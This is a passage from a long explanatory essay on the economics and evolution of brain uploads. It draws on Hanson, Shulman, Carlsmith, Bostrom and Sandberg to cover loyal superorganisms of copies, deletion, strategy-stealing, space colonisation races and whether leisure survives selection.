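The results also suggest that ruthlessness could matter more in an extreme contest than in an ordinary office. Suppose that the ability to gain power follows a bell curve and that its true correlation with disagreeableness is 0.14, the upper end of the confidence interval. The person best at gaining power out of a million would then, on average, be more disagreeable than about 75% of people. If the correlation were −0.04, the lower end, that person would on average be slightly nicer than most. Even a well-run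 study of a few hundred graduates is too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

Only about a third of the people sent the first survey answered it, although their personalities did not differ from those of the people who didn't. All of them had attended American universities. The studies measured how people gained power, not how long they kept it. Anderson and colleagues stress that nasty people reach the top as often as nice ones, so organisations evidently do little to keep them out.

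*Do nice guys--and gals--really finish last?* (Judge, Livingston and Hurst, 2012) found across four studies that agreeable people earned less, and that the difference was larger for men. A newspaper column, *Nice guys finish last?* (McFeatters, 2011), gives the gap for men in a survey of 3,500 workers as 18%, or $9,770 a year. A research brief on the study says that women gained very little from being disagreeable and that men benefited from being moderately so. The fourth study, an experiment, supported the idea that people penalise agreeable men for not behaving the way men are expected to. Such a penalty is better evidence of employers' attitudes than of how useful ruthlessness is. The Psychologist reports that agreeable people in the third study had stronger social networks, more life satisfaction and less stress.

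A pay gap between agreeable and disagreeable uploads might help either lineage, depending on whether employers or the uploads themselves decide on copies. If an agreeable upload does the same work as a disagreeable one for 18% less, employers should want more copies of the agreeable one, which is Hanson's point about the lawyer who accepts the lowest wage. But if agreeable people earn less because they produce less, employers would have no reason to prefer them. And if a lineage has to pay for its own copies, low pay slows its growth. When it costs 10 a year to run a copy, a disagreeable lawyer paid 20 has 10 left to spend on new copies, while an agreeable one paid 16.4 has 6.4. The disagreeable lawyer's lineage could then grow faster as long as it could find enough clients at the higher price.

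### How often must cheats meet their victims again?

In the games, cheating stops paying when victims meet the cheat again and know who it was. The usual payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma show how much of each it takes. Let *p* be the chance that two players will meet again after any given round, and *q* the chance that a victim finds out who cheated it. A victim who finds out never cooperates with the cheat again, and one who doesn't find out carries on as before. Cheating gains 2 points at once, since it earns 5 when cooperating would have earned 3. If the cheat is found out, it loses 2 points in every later round, because it earns 1 when it could have earned 3. The expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), so honesty pays if

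2*q* × *p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ 2, which is the same as *p*(1 + *q*) ≥ 1

If victims always find out they were cheated, honesty pays when players expect to meet at least twice in total. The minimum rises to 11 meetings if victims find out one time in ten, and to 101 if they find out one time in a hundred. Good records can therefore partly make up for brief relationships, but if victims never find out, no number of meetings is enough.

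Much ordinary work for uploads should pass this test, since the same lineages would work for the same clients for years and a client could warn others. But copying makes the test easier to fail, because a dishonest upload could start a copy under a new name for each job, and its victims would not know they had dealt with the same mind before. Clients would then need some way to connect a running copy with its lineage.

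The sum also includes only the losses that victims can impose on a cheat. If the victim is a stranger with nothing to offer in later rounds, the cheat loses nothing by being found out. Selecting whole teams by their output would not solve this, because a team can raise its output by harming outsiders.

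## Would copies of one person sacrifice themselves for their group?

A superorganism of copies of one person could be far more loyal than a cage of related hens, because its members would accept deletion for the group's sake. Shulman compared such groups to the social insects in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a seminar he gave in Oxford in January 2010. In a paper that year, he argued that these groups would outcompete uploads who cared about their own survival, and would become most of the population in an unregulated market.

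### What deletion makes possible

Giving each short job to a fresh copy of a worker at her best could greatly raise output. Suppose a contract lawyer works eight hours in every 24 and averages 60% of her best pace. She does the equivalent of 4.8 hours a day at her best. Fresh copies running one after another on the same machine would do 24, or five times as much. For a longer job, one copy could read the whole file, and the employer could then save its state and start a new copy from it for each clause of the contract. The gain comes from handing the machine to a fresh copy, so each copy has to stop when its time is up. Shulman expects that copies who cared about themselves would rather escape.

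Employers might offer copies retirement instead of deletion. According to *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), a review of *The Age of Em*, Hanson thinks uploads could split off "spurs" that work for as little as a few minutes and then enjoy a long retirement at a slower speed. That might satisfy copies who fear deletion, but the retirees would accumulate. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that an upload economy might double roughly every month. If each machine sent one copy an hour into retirement and the number of machines doubled monthly, there would eventually be about a thousand retirees per working machine. If they ran at a thousandth of working speed, and cost a thousandth as much, they would use about as much hardware as the workers. At a hundred-thousandth of working speed, they would add only about 1% to the hardware needed, but each would take more than eleven years to experience an hour.

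Training would require even more deletion. Shulman imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, testing them all, and using the best as the template for the next round. Suppose one standard deviation is worth 2% of output. The best of a thousand copies would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, so picking it would raise output by about 6.5% a round, and ten rounds would nearly double it. This assumes that the best copies were not just lucky and that new improvements keep turning up. The lineage would discard almost 10,000 copies in the process. If they all insisted on living, it would have to support them even though they could no longer compete with the best. Shulman also considers changing the software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such changes to leave copies impaired or mentally ill, and few of those copies could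 earn enough to support themselves.

Some of these methods would work on only one kind of mind, so a lineage willing to run the trials on itself would build up a lead that rivals could not easily copy.

Deletion would also help with trust. Because copies start out with the same motives, an employer can learn about all of them by testing some. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the running software. A copy that turns down a staged bribe may then realise it was staged, which makes it unsuitable for the next trial, so the testers would delete it and start another. The group would also need deletion to replace workers before their loyalties drift. It would have to act early, because a copy that has begun to value its own life is the one it most needs to replace and the one most likely to resist.

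Tests could still miss rare failures. If 3,000 copies all pass, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1%, or a million failures among a billion working copies.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose an ordinary upload does 10 units of work a year, sells each for 1, and pays 10 for her machine, so she breaks even. A rival superorganism gets 11 units out of the same machine and can break even at a price of about 0.91. As it expands, the price falls towards 0.91, her income falls towards 9.1, and she can no longer pay for her machine. A human lawyer who earned 100 and could live on 10 would survive the same competition with an income of 91.

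Only uploads who depend on wages face this danger, and it also depends on how close wages come to subsistence. If wages settled at four times the cost of the hardware, the upper end of what Hanson expects, the ordinary upload would earn 40 and could still support herself if a rival had a 10% lead. A fivefold lead, like the lawyer's above, could cut her income to 8, which is too little to live on.

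Shulman expects a superorganism to limit its numbers and keep some of the profit, as a software company does by charging for licences. If it copied itself as fast as it could, it would push the price of its labour down to its own costs and have nothing left to pay for the next round of training. Members who all wanted the group to prosper would not want to undercut it, but self-concerned copies would each be tempted to sell an extra copy on the side, and only courts could stop them. Patents and copyrights might help, but Shulman expects pirates to have a stronger motive than ever, because labour makes up much more of a firm's costs than software does.

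### Who would accept deletion?

Some people might accept deletion because they wouldn't regard it as death. Shulman cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness, psychological continuity, or both, rather than personal identity. He called this Relation R. Two stages of a life are connected if direct links join them, such as a memory of an experience or an intention later carried out. They are continuous if overlapping chains of strong connections join them, as when an old woman has forgotten her childhood but remembers being forty, and at forty remembered being ten.

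Philosophers often test such views by imagining a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere from new matter. *Who Are You?* (Carroll, 2009) reports how 931 philosophers answered when a survey asked whether the traveller survives. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* (Bourget and Chalmers) asked a larger group the same question, and also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation.

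| Question | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Teletransporter, 2020 | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Digital emulation, 2020 | 27% | 54% | 18% |

The apparent move towards "death" on the teletransporter probably doesn't mean that many philosophers changed their minds. The later survey covered many more departments, and its figures leave out people who skipped the question. At departments comparable to those in the first survey, the shift on the teletransporter was not among the ten largest. The question about emulation is more relevant here, and about twice as many philosophers answered that they expected death as survival.

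Even the philosophers who answered "survival" were judging an easier case than the one Shulman's workers would face. The traveller has a successor who remembers stepping into the machine. Similarly, an upload who plans at nine in the morning to make twelve copies can regard all twelve as her own future. But when a copy is deleted after an hour's work, nobody will remember that hour. The next copy is a sibling who shares its past only up to nine o'clock. Shulman acknowledges that the 2009 question didn't cover siblings. Someone who cares mainly about psychological similarity could still regard the deleted hour as merely forgotten, as Hanson does in his example of the drunken party.

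*You Survive Teletransportation* offers another way to become less afraid of deletion. It argues that teletransportation does not differ in any relevant way from ordinary survival, and adds that the same argument may show we have little self-interested reason to care about surviving.

Other people might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Someone who judges acts by their results might agree to be replaced by a copy that would do more good.

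The majority who expect death would not prevent this, because a superorganism needs only one capable original with suitable views, and lenders and employers would have reason to look for her. But the people most eager to become uploads may be unsuitable. A reader commenting on *Shulman On Superorgs*, the post in which Hanson later replied to Shulman, doubted that anyone selfish enough to put their own cryonic preservation ahead of other people's welfare could be loyal to a superorganism.

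Sharing values also isn't enough to make copies sacrifice themselves for their group. Two copies of a greedy man agree that money is worth having, but each wants it for himself. Another reader of Hanson's post pointed out that a group of uploads who all believed the individual was paramount, or who were all psychopaths, would gain none of a superorganism's advantages. People who are ruthless for their own benefit would therefore make poor members of a superorganism.

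Even a fairly self-centred original would have some reason to make her copies care about one another. Suppose she is about to split into two, and one copy will have the chance to give up one unit of benefit so that the other gains three. Before the split, she cares about both futures equally and wants that copy to do it, but a selfish copy would refuse once they had split. Shulman concludes that she would want to strengthen her copies' concern for each other, using the same experiments in education that make them better workers. Experience might weaken that concern, since the copy who gives something up remembers the loss but never feels the other's gain. Frequently replacing the copies from a saved state would limit this.

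### A war in which nine out of ten die

Shulman describes a hypothetical war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. For inhabitants who care about their own lives, an attack means a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism, Shulman writes, the loss would be "no worse than the normal deletion and replacement of everyday affairs", because it could build new hardware with the spoils and fill it with copies.

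Suppose each side starts with a million uploads, and the attacker ends the war with 100,000 and the resources of both sides. It needs about 3.3 doublings to get back to a million and 4.3 to reach two million. If its population doubled every month, as Hanson thinks an upload economy might, it would reach the first figure in a little over three months and the second in less than five. The war would probably destroy many factories, so recovery could be slower. Even with one doubling a year, the lineage would be twice its original size after about four years.

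| | Uploads who care about themselves | A superorganism |
|---|---|---|
| What retaliation costs | A 90% chance of death for each | 90% of its running copies |
| What can make up for it | Nothing, for those who die | New copies from saved states |
| Who benefits from victory | The surviving 10% | The lineage as a whole |

The example depends on the first strike being certain to succeed. If the victim had a real chance of surviving and destroying every machine and archive the attacker had, a superorganism that struck first would be making the kind of all-or-nothing bet that ruins lineages in the long run. An attacker with archives hidden far away could be bolder.

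Two superorganisms facing each other might be in more danger than one facing a nation of individuals. Each would know that the threat of losing 90% of its copies would not deter the other, so each would have a reason to strike first. Only a threat to the saved states could deter either side.

Ordinary people's fear of death is not a perfect safeguard against war either. The people who decide to go to war are not always the ones who die in it, and a selfish ruler with a deep bunker might view the loss of 90% of his subjects much as a superorganism would. The difference in the superorganism Shulman describes is that the population would share the ruler's view.

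### Devotion that stops at the edge of the group

Biologists have a simple rule, due to W. D. Hamilton, for when natural selection favours helping others at a cost to oneself. A disposition to help spreads if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to whoever receives the help, both measured in offspring. The relatedness *r* is 1/2 for full siblings and roughly zero for strangers. For exact copies it is 1. A copy that gives up its machine loses one running copy. If the machine then supports a replacement that works even slightly better, the lineage grows faster, and the willingness to make way spreads with it. Helping a stranger spreads only if the helper's lineage gets something back.

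The rule makes it plausible that selection would produce uploads who would die for their own lineage without hesitation and care little about anyone else's. Shulman's tests would push in the same direction, since they check a copy's loyalty to the group. As with Muir's hens, nobody would test how members treat outsiders. A lineage of unselfish members can therefore be ruthless. In the war example, the attacking copies give up their lives for no personal gain, but together they dispossess and kill a million people.

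However, working in short shifts and training by trial don't require hostility. Copies of a doctor who would give her life for her patients could run the same trials and accept the same deletions as copies of a conquering general. The general's lineage has an advantage only when there is something to seize and a good chance of keeping it. Where outsiders are mostly customers, the doctor's lineage may do just as well. A superorganism's common aim would come from the person copied, which is why Shulman wants the first uploads to be chosen carefully. He also thinks incorruptible copies could be useful as police and treaty inspectors.

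### Could contracts do the same job?

Hanson replied to Shulman in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*. Before that, a commenter in a LessWrong thread about Shulman's paper had accused Hanson's posts on uploads of "individualism bias", and the thread's author had complained that Hanson was ignoring the paper. In his reply, Hanson accepts that copies who share values can coordinate better, but he doubts that the improvement would be large or require few resources.

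His broadest objection is that loyalty tends to weaken as groups grow. The parts of one brain share their aims more closely than the members of a family do, and a team or firm is more united than a nation. If sharing values became easier, he would expect united groups to be somewhat larger than today's, but not worldwide. He also notes that people can want the same thing and still coordinate badly. For example, two copies who both want to save their firm may ruin it if each assumes the other is dealing with the tax office.

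Hanson reads Shulman as assuming that a mind's values could be stored unchanged, like a small file, while the rest of the mind learned new things. He replies that it is far from obvious that values can be separated in this way. Copies who adapt to different work may come to want different things, and finding and correcting those differences might take a lot of resources. Copies in close contact could compare notes, which should slow their drift apart but wouldn't make them interchangeable.

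Restarting every copy from one trusted state would avoid that problem but sacrifice some specialised skill. Suppose three lawyers who have spent years on patents, wills and shipping each score 100 in their own field, while the best single lawyer for all three fields scores 80 in each. A lineage that always starts from the all-rounder would produce a fifth less in each field, and there may be no easy way to merge the three specialists into one mind. The lineage could keep a separate saved state for each field, but it would then have three groups who had spent years apart and might no longer agree. Hanson adds that evolution has already shaped human minds to be loyal team members, so making them much more loyal might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

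His other main argument is that uploads could get most of Shulman's gains from property, contracts and trade. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little, without having to love the farmers who replaced them. An upload can also agree, before it makes a copy, that the copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for it. Hanson grants that this would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but thinks it would need much less selection than creating devoted servants of a superorganism. Uploads would need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft and enslavement by other lineages, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would cost little more.

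This argument is strong where there are courts or an owner who controls the hardware. Whoever runs the machine can stop a copy at the agreed time whether or not the copy still agrees, so short shifts and mass training trials don't strictly require devotion. Specialists could also work short shifts under contract, which would give them the fivefold gain without the loss of skill. But a copy's attitude would still matter while it was running. One that dreaded the end of its hour and had access to a client's secrets could do a lot of damage in its last few minutes.

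Contracts help much less in Shulman's war. No court could compensate the 90% who died, and soldiers who had signed up on good terms might still refuse to launch the attack. But armies have long sent unwilling people to their deaths, which supports Hanson's point that people can act together without sharing values.

Hanson and Shulman disagree more about loyalty than about deletion. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most uploads to be temporary copies, deleted after a short task, and whole teams to be copied together. He also added to his 2011 post that each range of tasks would have a natural scale of training, at which all the workers would be copies of one intensively trained upload and would find it easier to agree. He saw no reason to expect this to produce much more unity on larger scales. But a lineage with a billion members who trusted one another completely could dominate a single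 trade and be as indifferent to outsiders as Shulman's attackers, without coming close to ruling the world.

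## Could kind uploads compete without giving up their values?

A lineage descended from a kind doctor could use the same short shifts, training trials and investments as one descended from a conquering general. If it can always match its rivals this way, competition need not make it less kind. It would get rich by whatever methods work and later spend the money on what it cares about.

Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth and can earn 5% a month. The first reinvests everything. The second gives away a fifth of its earnings each month, so it grows by only 4%. After 500 months, or about 42 years, the generous lineage owns less than 1% of their combined wealth. If it had reinvested everything and waited until the end to give, it would own half, and could give away more than 400 times as much in total.

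The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave this idea its usual name in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), where he asked whether humans could compete with AI systems that have different aims. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can decide how to use later.

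For uploads, the assumption favours whoever starts with the most wealth. If kind lineages own 90% of the wealth and a ruthless group owns the rest, the kind lineages could divide into nine groups, each as rich as the ruthless one, and each could copy its methods. All ten groups should then expect equal shares of the future, so the kind lineages should expect to keep their 90%.

The programmer Wei Dai told Christiano that it was unjustified to assume successful imitation by default. People make mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, and they can't copy a strategy they don't understand. A kind lineage might watch a rival grow and never work out how. Christiano replied that he meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments. He also worried that people might hand their resources to an AI with other aims because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Kind uploads could similarly lose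 their share by entrusting their savings to a ruthless manager.

### Waiting until the contest is over

Saving kindness for later works only if the contest eventually ends, as it might in space. Because the universe is expanding, ships can never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, so settlers will eventually run out of new ones. A kind civilisation could spread at close to top speed and start creating good lives once there was nothing left to claim. Its ships would have to carry instructions to do this, but these would add almost nothing to a ship's weight. If they slowed a ship by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind over a journey of ten billion light years, though even that delay would eventually decide the race if there were always more galaxies to claim.

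Competition among uploads on a single planet has no such end point, because lineages can still displace one another once all the hardware is in use. A kind lineage could stop competing only if nobody could seize its machines or make them too expensive for it to run. It would be safer if it owned its computers and power supply, because rivals who kept growing could bid up the rent on anything it leased.

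Hanson argues in *Long Views Are Competitive* that the further ahead people plan, the more competition limits what they can pursue. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can skip work and meals to make art all day, but planning for the next decade means she needs an income and has to keep her friends. Similarly, a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the year, but it is less likely to last for decades. An upload who puts off being kind for a thousand years would therefore have to live much as her rivals do until then.

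By the end she might no longer want what she had been saving for. Unlike a biological person, an upload might avoid this by archiving herself at the start, letting her copies earn the money, and waking up to spend it. But she would have to rely on those copies, after a thousand years in business, to hand over their fortune to someone who was by then a stranger.

### Races that nobody wants, and people who want the race

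In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values might be at a disadvantage even if everyone had AI that faithfully served their aims. He thinks people often confuse races that every side would prefer to avoid with contests against someone who wants the race for its own sake.

Suppose two lineages own 100 machines each, and each switches 30 of them to running weapons because the other has. Neither is any safer, and each has 30 fewer machines for the things it values. Both would gain from a treaty, provided each could check that the other was keeping it. This is true even if one wants to fund hospitals and the other only wants more copies of itself. Carlsmith is optimistic that agreements can prevent many races of this kind, because nobody wants the waste.

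Someone who likes building weapons has no reason to sign an arms treaty, and an agreement to stop wasting resources would have the same problem with the agents Carlsmith calls "locusts", who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. Someone who wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips, a stock example of a pointless aim in writing about AI, would consider that a terrible waste of material and could agree to stop. The locust would refuse, because burning resources to grow faster is what it wants.

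Most replication-maximizing uploads would not be locusts in this sense. An upload who wants as many copies of herself as possible has a reason to sign the treaty, because any machine that runs weapons could have run a copy of her instead. Bargaining would fail with lineages that had come to love growth or victory for its own sake. Few originals would probably start out that way, but Carlsmith thinks competition may push values in that direction, since wanting power for its own sake could help people gain it. He also admits that the locust is a slightly unfair example, because he chose it to defeat the hopeful argument. The actual competitors may not include a locust.

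### What a kind upload could not copy

Carlsmith lists several more ordinary reasons why good people might be unable to imitate the methods that win. One is that they follow moral rules, so a rival may lie, cheat and steal when a kind lineage won't. The kind lineage loses little from this among regular clients who can identify a cheat, but it could lose a lot in one-off deals with strangers.

Another problem is that the winning method may itself do harm. This is the hardest problem for someone who refuses to make miserable copies of herself. Suppose that frightened, exhausted copies produce 5% more per machine than contented ones, and that output pays for new copies. If she and a rival who is willing to make his copies miserable start with equal numbers, he has 99 copies for every one of hers after about 94 rounds of copying. If wages are close to subsistence, she may be unable to pay for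 her machines long before that. Patience can't help her, because using the method would make her copies suffer while they earned the money, and nothing she did with it later would undo that.

Whether she can imitate him depends on why she objects. She might accept a century of misery in exchange for a million good years afterwards if she judges acts by their total results, but she can't if she believes that nobody may treat a person this way, whatever the results. Carlsmith notes that the strategy-stealing assumption comes from a tradition that mostly judges acts by their results. Even on that view, the copies who suffered would not be the ones who enjoyed the reward.

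A kind upload may not need to make her workers miserable to compete. Hanson and Caplan didn't settle whether terror makes skilled workers more productive, and if it doesn't, she loses nothing by refusing to use it. She could also live on other people's labour. Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it, using the example of a parent who hires a guard to protect her children. The guard has to be good at guarding but doesn't have to share the parent's concern for them. Similarly, a kind upload could own machines, hire lineages that enjoy hard work, and keep a few copies of herself in comfort. But she would need some capital to start, and her contented workers would have to keep up with other people's miserable ones.

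Kind uploads might also have dependants, such as biological relatives or old copies who can no longer earn a living. Supporting them would slow the lineage's growth, but blackmail could be a bigger problem. A ruthless lineage could threaten to release a plague that would kill biological humans but leave uploads unharmed. If it didn't care about any biological humans, its victims couldn't make an equivalent threat in return. Backups would protect uploaded dependants but not biological ones.

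Preventing value drift also puts a lineage at a disadvantage. A careful lineage must either check that its copies have kept their values after years of work or a software change, or keep restarting them from a trusted saved state and lose some specialised skill. A founder who wants powerful successors and doesn't mind what they value can skip the checks and let his copies adapt to anything. Countries have sometimes gained lasting influence this way, through colonies that later broke away.

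However, a careless founder's successors won't reliably inherit his carelessness, and some may turn out kind. The most successful lineages might therefore tolerate some drift while still trying to limit it. If so, new variants would keep appearing and competing, so kind founders could not settle the future's values once and then stop worrying about selection.

Rivals might also gain an advantage by taking less time to consider the harm a change could do. Suppose a change to the software lets a lineage double its numbers every month instead of every two months, and a kind lineage spends six months finding out whether the change hurts its copies. By then, a lineage that adopted the change immediately is eight times as large. If the change also drives nine out of ten lineages mad, adopting it was probably a bad gamble for each of them. But if a hundred lineages took the risk, about ten would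 stay sane and have an eightfold lead.

Carlsmith adds that it may be easier to persuade people of some values than others. "Make more of us" is a simpler message than most moral codes. A kind lineage could refuse to listen to outsiders, but that would be difficult while it still needed customers.

Ruthless lineages could also have some of these handicaps. When a questioner raised this after the talk, Carlsmith agreed that an agent with bad values could also have moral rules or vulnerable people to protect. A cruel man may be devoted to his frail parents, for example. Kind lineages may also find it easier to borrow money and keep clients. Another questioner suggested that markets reward goodness, and Carlsmith answered that they satisfy the preferences of whoever has money. Clients who would pay extra for work by contented copies could therefore keep kind lineages in business, but only while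 those clients had enough money to do so.

### Why a race for empty stars rewards speed

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a race to colonise space in which the winners would have little to spare for anything except speed. A ship called a seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and builds a colony, which launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first to land gets it. Hanson assumes that colonists differ in their values and are free to act on them, and that the race has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is in front.

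The average number of new colonies that each colony founds, while there are still plenty of empty oases, is

*G* = *R*/(*C* × *A*)

where *R* is the resources it has available to make seeds at launch, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey.

Suppose *G* is 10 for the colonies in front. One of them could still found at least one new colony if it launched earlier with fewer resources, or sent its seeds faster and lost more of them. Its descendants would then reach the empty stars first. Others could overtake them in the same way, until *G* fell to 1 and no colony could go faster without dying out. Each colony would then be putting everything it gained by growing into speed, and one that launched a million seeds could expect only one to found a new colony.

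Hanson also works out how much these colonists would spend on tougher seeds. Suppose the danger is the same all along the route and only one seed in a trillion survives. Halving the danger per light year would raise the odds to the square root of that, or one in a million. A colony would therefore be willing to spend up to a million times as much on each tougher seed.

Once the wave of colonists has settled into a steady pattern, colonists in the model have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep pace with the wave. A colony that stopped to enjoy its star would drop out of the lead, but it might still do well, because in the model the wave leaves large amounts of unused resources behind it. Colonists in a hurry have no interest in places where growth is slow, so a kind lineage that had fallen behind could settle there if nobody attacked it. The model doesn't show how safe that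 lineage would be, because it ignores differences in how hard places are to defend.

Carlsmith cites this race as one that everyone would prefer to slow down, but an agreement to go slower would need someone to enforce it. In an email exchange with Wei Dai, Hanson (1998) estimated that the resources needed to catch anyone who slipped ahead would rise roughly exponentially with their lead. Hanson (2008) later wrote that whether greedy or restrained personalities prevail depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If cheats are so hard to catch once they have left, that era would probably have to come before the first ships depart.

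Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, doubts that a fast expansion would waste so much. Hanson's colonists make many short hops, which gives selection many generations to work with. Ships that crossed directly to distant galaxies would go through only a few. Extra fuel also adds less and less speed. If a civilisation turns a fraction *f* of its available matter into ships and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, the ships travel at

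*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. Using half the matter as fuel gives 87% of light speed. Using 90% gives 99.5%, and 99% gives 99.995%. In practice, dust and radiation would limit ships to some lower speed, and burning more fuel after that would achieve nothing. Sandberg makes an exception for rivals who have all reached the limit and keep launching extra ships in the hope that one gets lucky.

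His analysis is also encouraging for kind lineages if they hold most of the resources. If two groups from the same species start together and can see each other's plans, the richer one can send a faster ship to every target the other chooses. Kind lineages with 60% of the resources could therefore take everything, but so could ruthless lineages with the same share.

The poorer side could still win if the richer one planned badly. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system immediately launches ships at 83% of light speed towards a target 200 light years away. They arrive after 240 years. The poorer group's ships would reach only 55% of light speed if it also launched immediately. But if it first spends some years gathering resources nearby, it can launch much faster ships and arrive after 214 years. It can arrive first if it gathers for between 7 and 40 years. The richer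 group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby resources itself.

### Could kind lineages defend what they had?

Sandberg assumes that nobody can take a star once someone else has claimed it, because defenders could destroy everything useful before an invader captured it. The invader would then have used up resources on the attack and gained nothing. He acknowledges that this might not deter invaders who wanted something other than resources. The threat might also fail for a kind lineage, because invaders might doubt that it would destroy its own people's homes. Backups at another star would make the threat more believable.

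Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that war in space would favour the defender, and their confidence surprises him. If they are wrong, a peaceful lineage would have to keep up with the arsenal of a neighbour who loved building weapons. He isn't certain that a universe run by locusts would be bleak, but he concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, at least against locusts, even though it would be dangerous to give anyone enough power to impose those limits.

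A reader who commented on the transcript thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence would have the advantage in most respects. On that estimate, doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. The 80% is a guess, since nobody has experience of war between stars. Sandberg expects the expansion itself to waste little, but he warns that colonists will lose the ability to enforce agreements as they spread apart. He thinks they could still waste a great deal if they leave with bad rules or none.

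The case for defence also relies on distance. But the first uploads would probably live on one planet, perhaps in a few data centres, and an attacker could reach them through a cable in a fraction of a second. A kind lineage that planned to save its wealth for the distant future would first need courts, guards or allies to help protect it there.

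## What would long selection do to leisure, feeling and consciousness?

Even with courts and guards to protect them, uploads could lose much of what makes life good without anyone treating them cruelly. Suppose two honest lawyers start with equal numbers of copies. One lets each of her copies sing for an hour in every hundred, while the other has his copies work that hour. If output pays for new copies and singing does nothing for output, his copies will outnumber hers by 99 to 1 after about 460 rounds of copying. Hardly any of the copies will then sing, even though he never wronged her and may be as kind as she is.

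In his 2004 paper, Bostrom describes two futures, "The Mindless Outsourcers" and "All-Work-And-No-Fun", in which losses like this have gone much further.

### Renting out a mind in pieces

In the outsourcers' story, neuroscientists learn to isolate single abilities in an uploaded mind, such as arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules built to a common standard would work together more easily, so the market would favour them. An upload could then save money by renting an arithmetic module only when she did her accounts. Later she might hire a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to read her goals and run her life. Uploads who still did everything themselves might enjoy it, as people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they would be less efficient than their rivals and would lose out over time.

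If neither the modules nor the networks they formed could feel anything, selection might eventually produce a rich and technically brilliant society that contained no one whose welfare mattered. Bostrom observes that people generally value companies and states only for what they do for conscious beings, and see nothing wrong with erasing a piece of code. He objects to a world whose machines have no experiences, but not to minds that run on silicon.

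The scenario assumes that minds built like ours are not the most efficient way to get work done. Bostrom admits that they might be. For example, a maths module may work well only with a language module tailored to it, in which case the most efficient arrangement could be roughly a whole person. But he sees no good reason to be confident of this, because human minds evolved in brains that can't copy their parts or exchange signals with other brains at high speed.

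He refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who explained in 1937 that firms do a job themselves when finding, bargaining with and checking an outside supplier would cost more. The same reasoning suggests that uploads would hand over some abilities to rented modules sooner than others. An upload can easily check a module's arithmetic, but checking whether it has chosen the right friends for her is much harder, so she might keep that decision for longer.

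In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala compares selection among uploads to an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman began in 1967. He put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, and kept moving some of the copies to fresh dishes. After 74 generations the strands had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220, because shorter strands copied faster and didn't need the other bases in the dish. Uploads would face harder demands than the RNA, since they would have to keep doing difficult, changing work to pay for their hardware. That should preserve many of their abilities, though not necessarily any enjoyment in using them.

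### Work without play

In Bostrom's other scenario, a future of unceasing drudgery, everyone stays conscious but humour, art and games have disappeared. A taste for such things helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but he questions whether it would help an upload. The scenario assumes that time spent on enjoyment loses more output than it restores. In Hanson's account, the winning lineages would keep whatever leisure made them more productive, so he and Bostrom disagree mainly about how much leisure that would be.

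Bostrom argues that the fact that evolution has produced feeling and play so far gives us little reason to trust it, because we could not have observed anything else. If life died out on 99.9% of planets before anyone there could think about the matter, everyone who did think about it would live on the other 0.1% and see a past in which evolution had succeeded. Even if progress up to now was very likely, the conditions that rewarded feeling and play might not last.

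### Would uploads still need to show off?

People danced and told jokes long before modern wealth gave them time to spare. One evolutionary explanation is that such behaviour advertises qualities that are hard to see directly. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry an extravagant tail, so peahens have evolved to prefer males that have one. An upload might likewise write poetry to impress clients and allies. If so, the work and support it gained would offset some of the time it spent writing.

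Bostrom doubts that display would save leisure. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads reproduce by copying rather than sex. Uploads might also have more efficient ways to prove their worth. Lenders today already look at bank statements rather than designer suits, and an auditor might be able to inspect an upload's mind directly and certify the results. If a lawyer needs 100 hours of poetry a year to prove that she is clever and an auditor can prove it in one, selection will favour lawyers who hire the auditor. Some displays are also not worth keeping. Bostrom mentions the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, whose chiefs competed by having huge amounts of wealth destroyed in public, and gangs who use violence to look tough.

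In *Play Will Persist*, Hanson answers that play is useful for much more than showing off. Birds, turtles and fish play, although nearly all animals live close to subsistence, and human foragers and farmers played a great deal on subsistence incomes. Play uses an estimated 2% to 15% of young animals' daily calories and can get them killed. One researcher saw sea lions kill 26 seal pups, 22 of which had been playing just beforehand. Hanson infers that a habit so widespread must be useful if it persists despite the energy it uses and the danger. He suggests that it helps animals and people practise skills, discover new methods, build trust and settle who ranks above whom. An auditor could replace some of these functions, but could not make discoveries on a worker's behalf.

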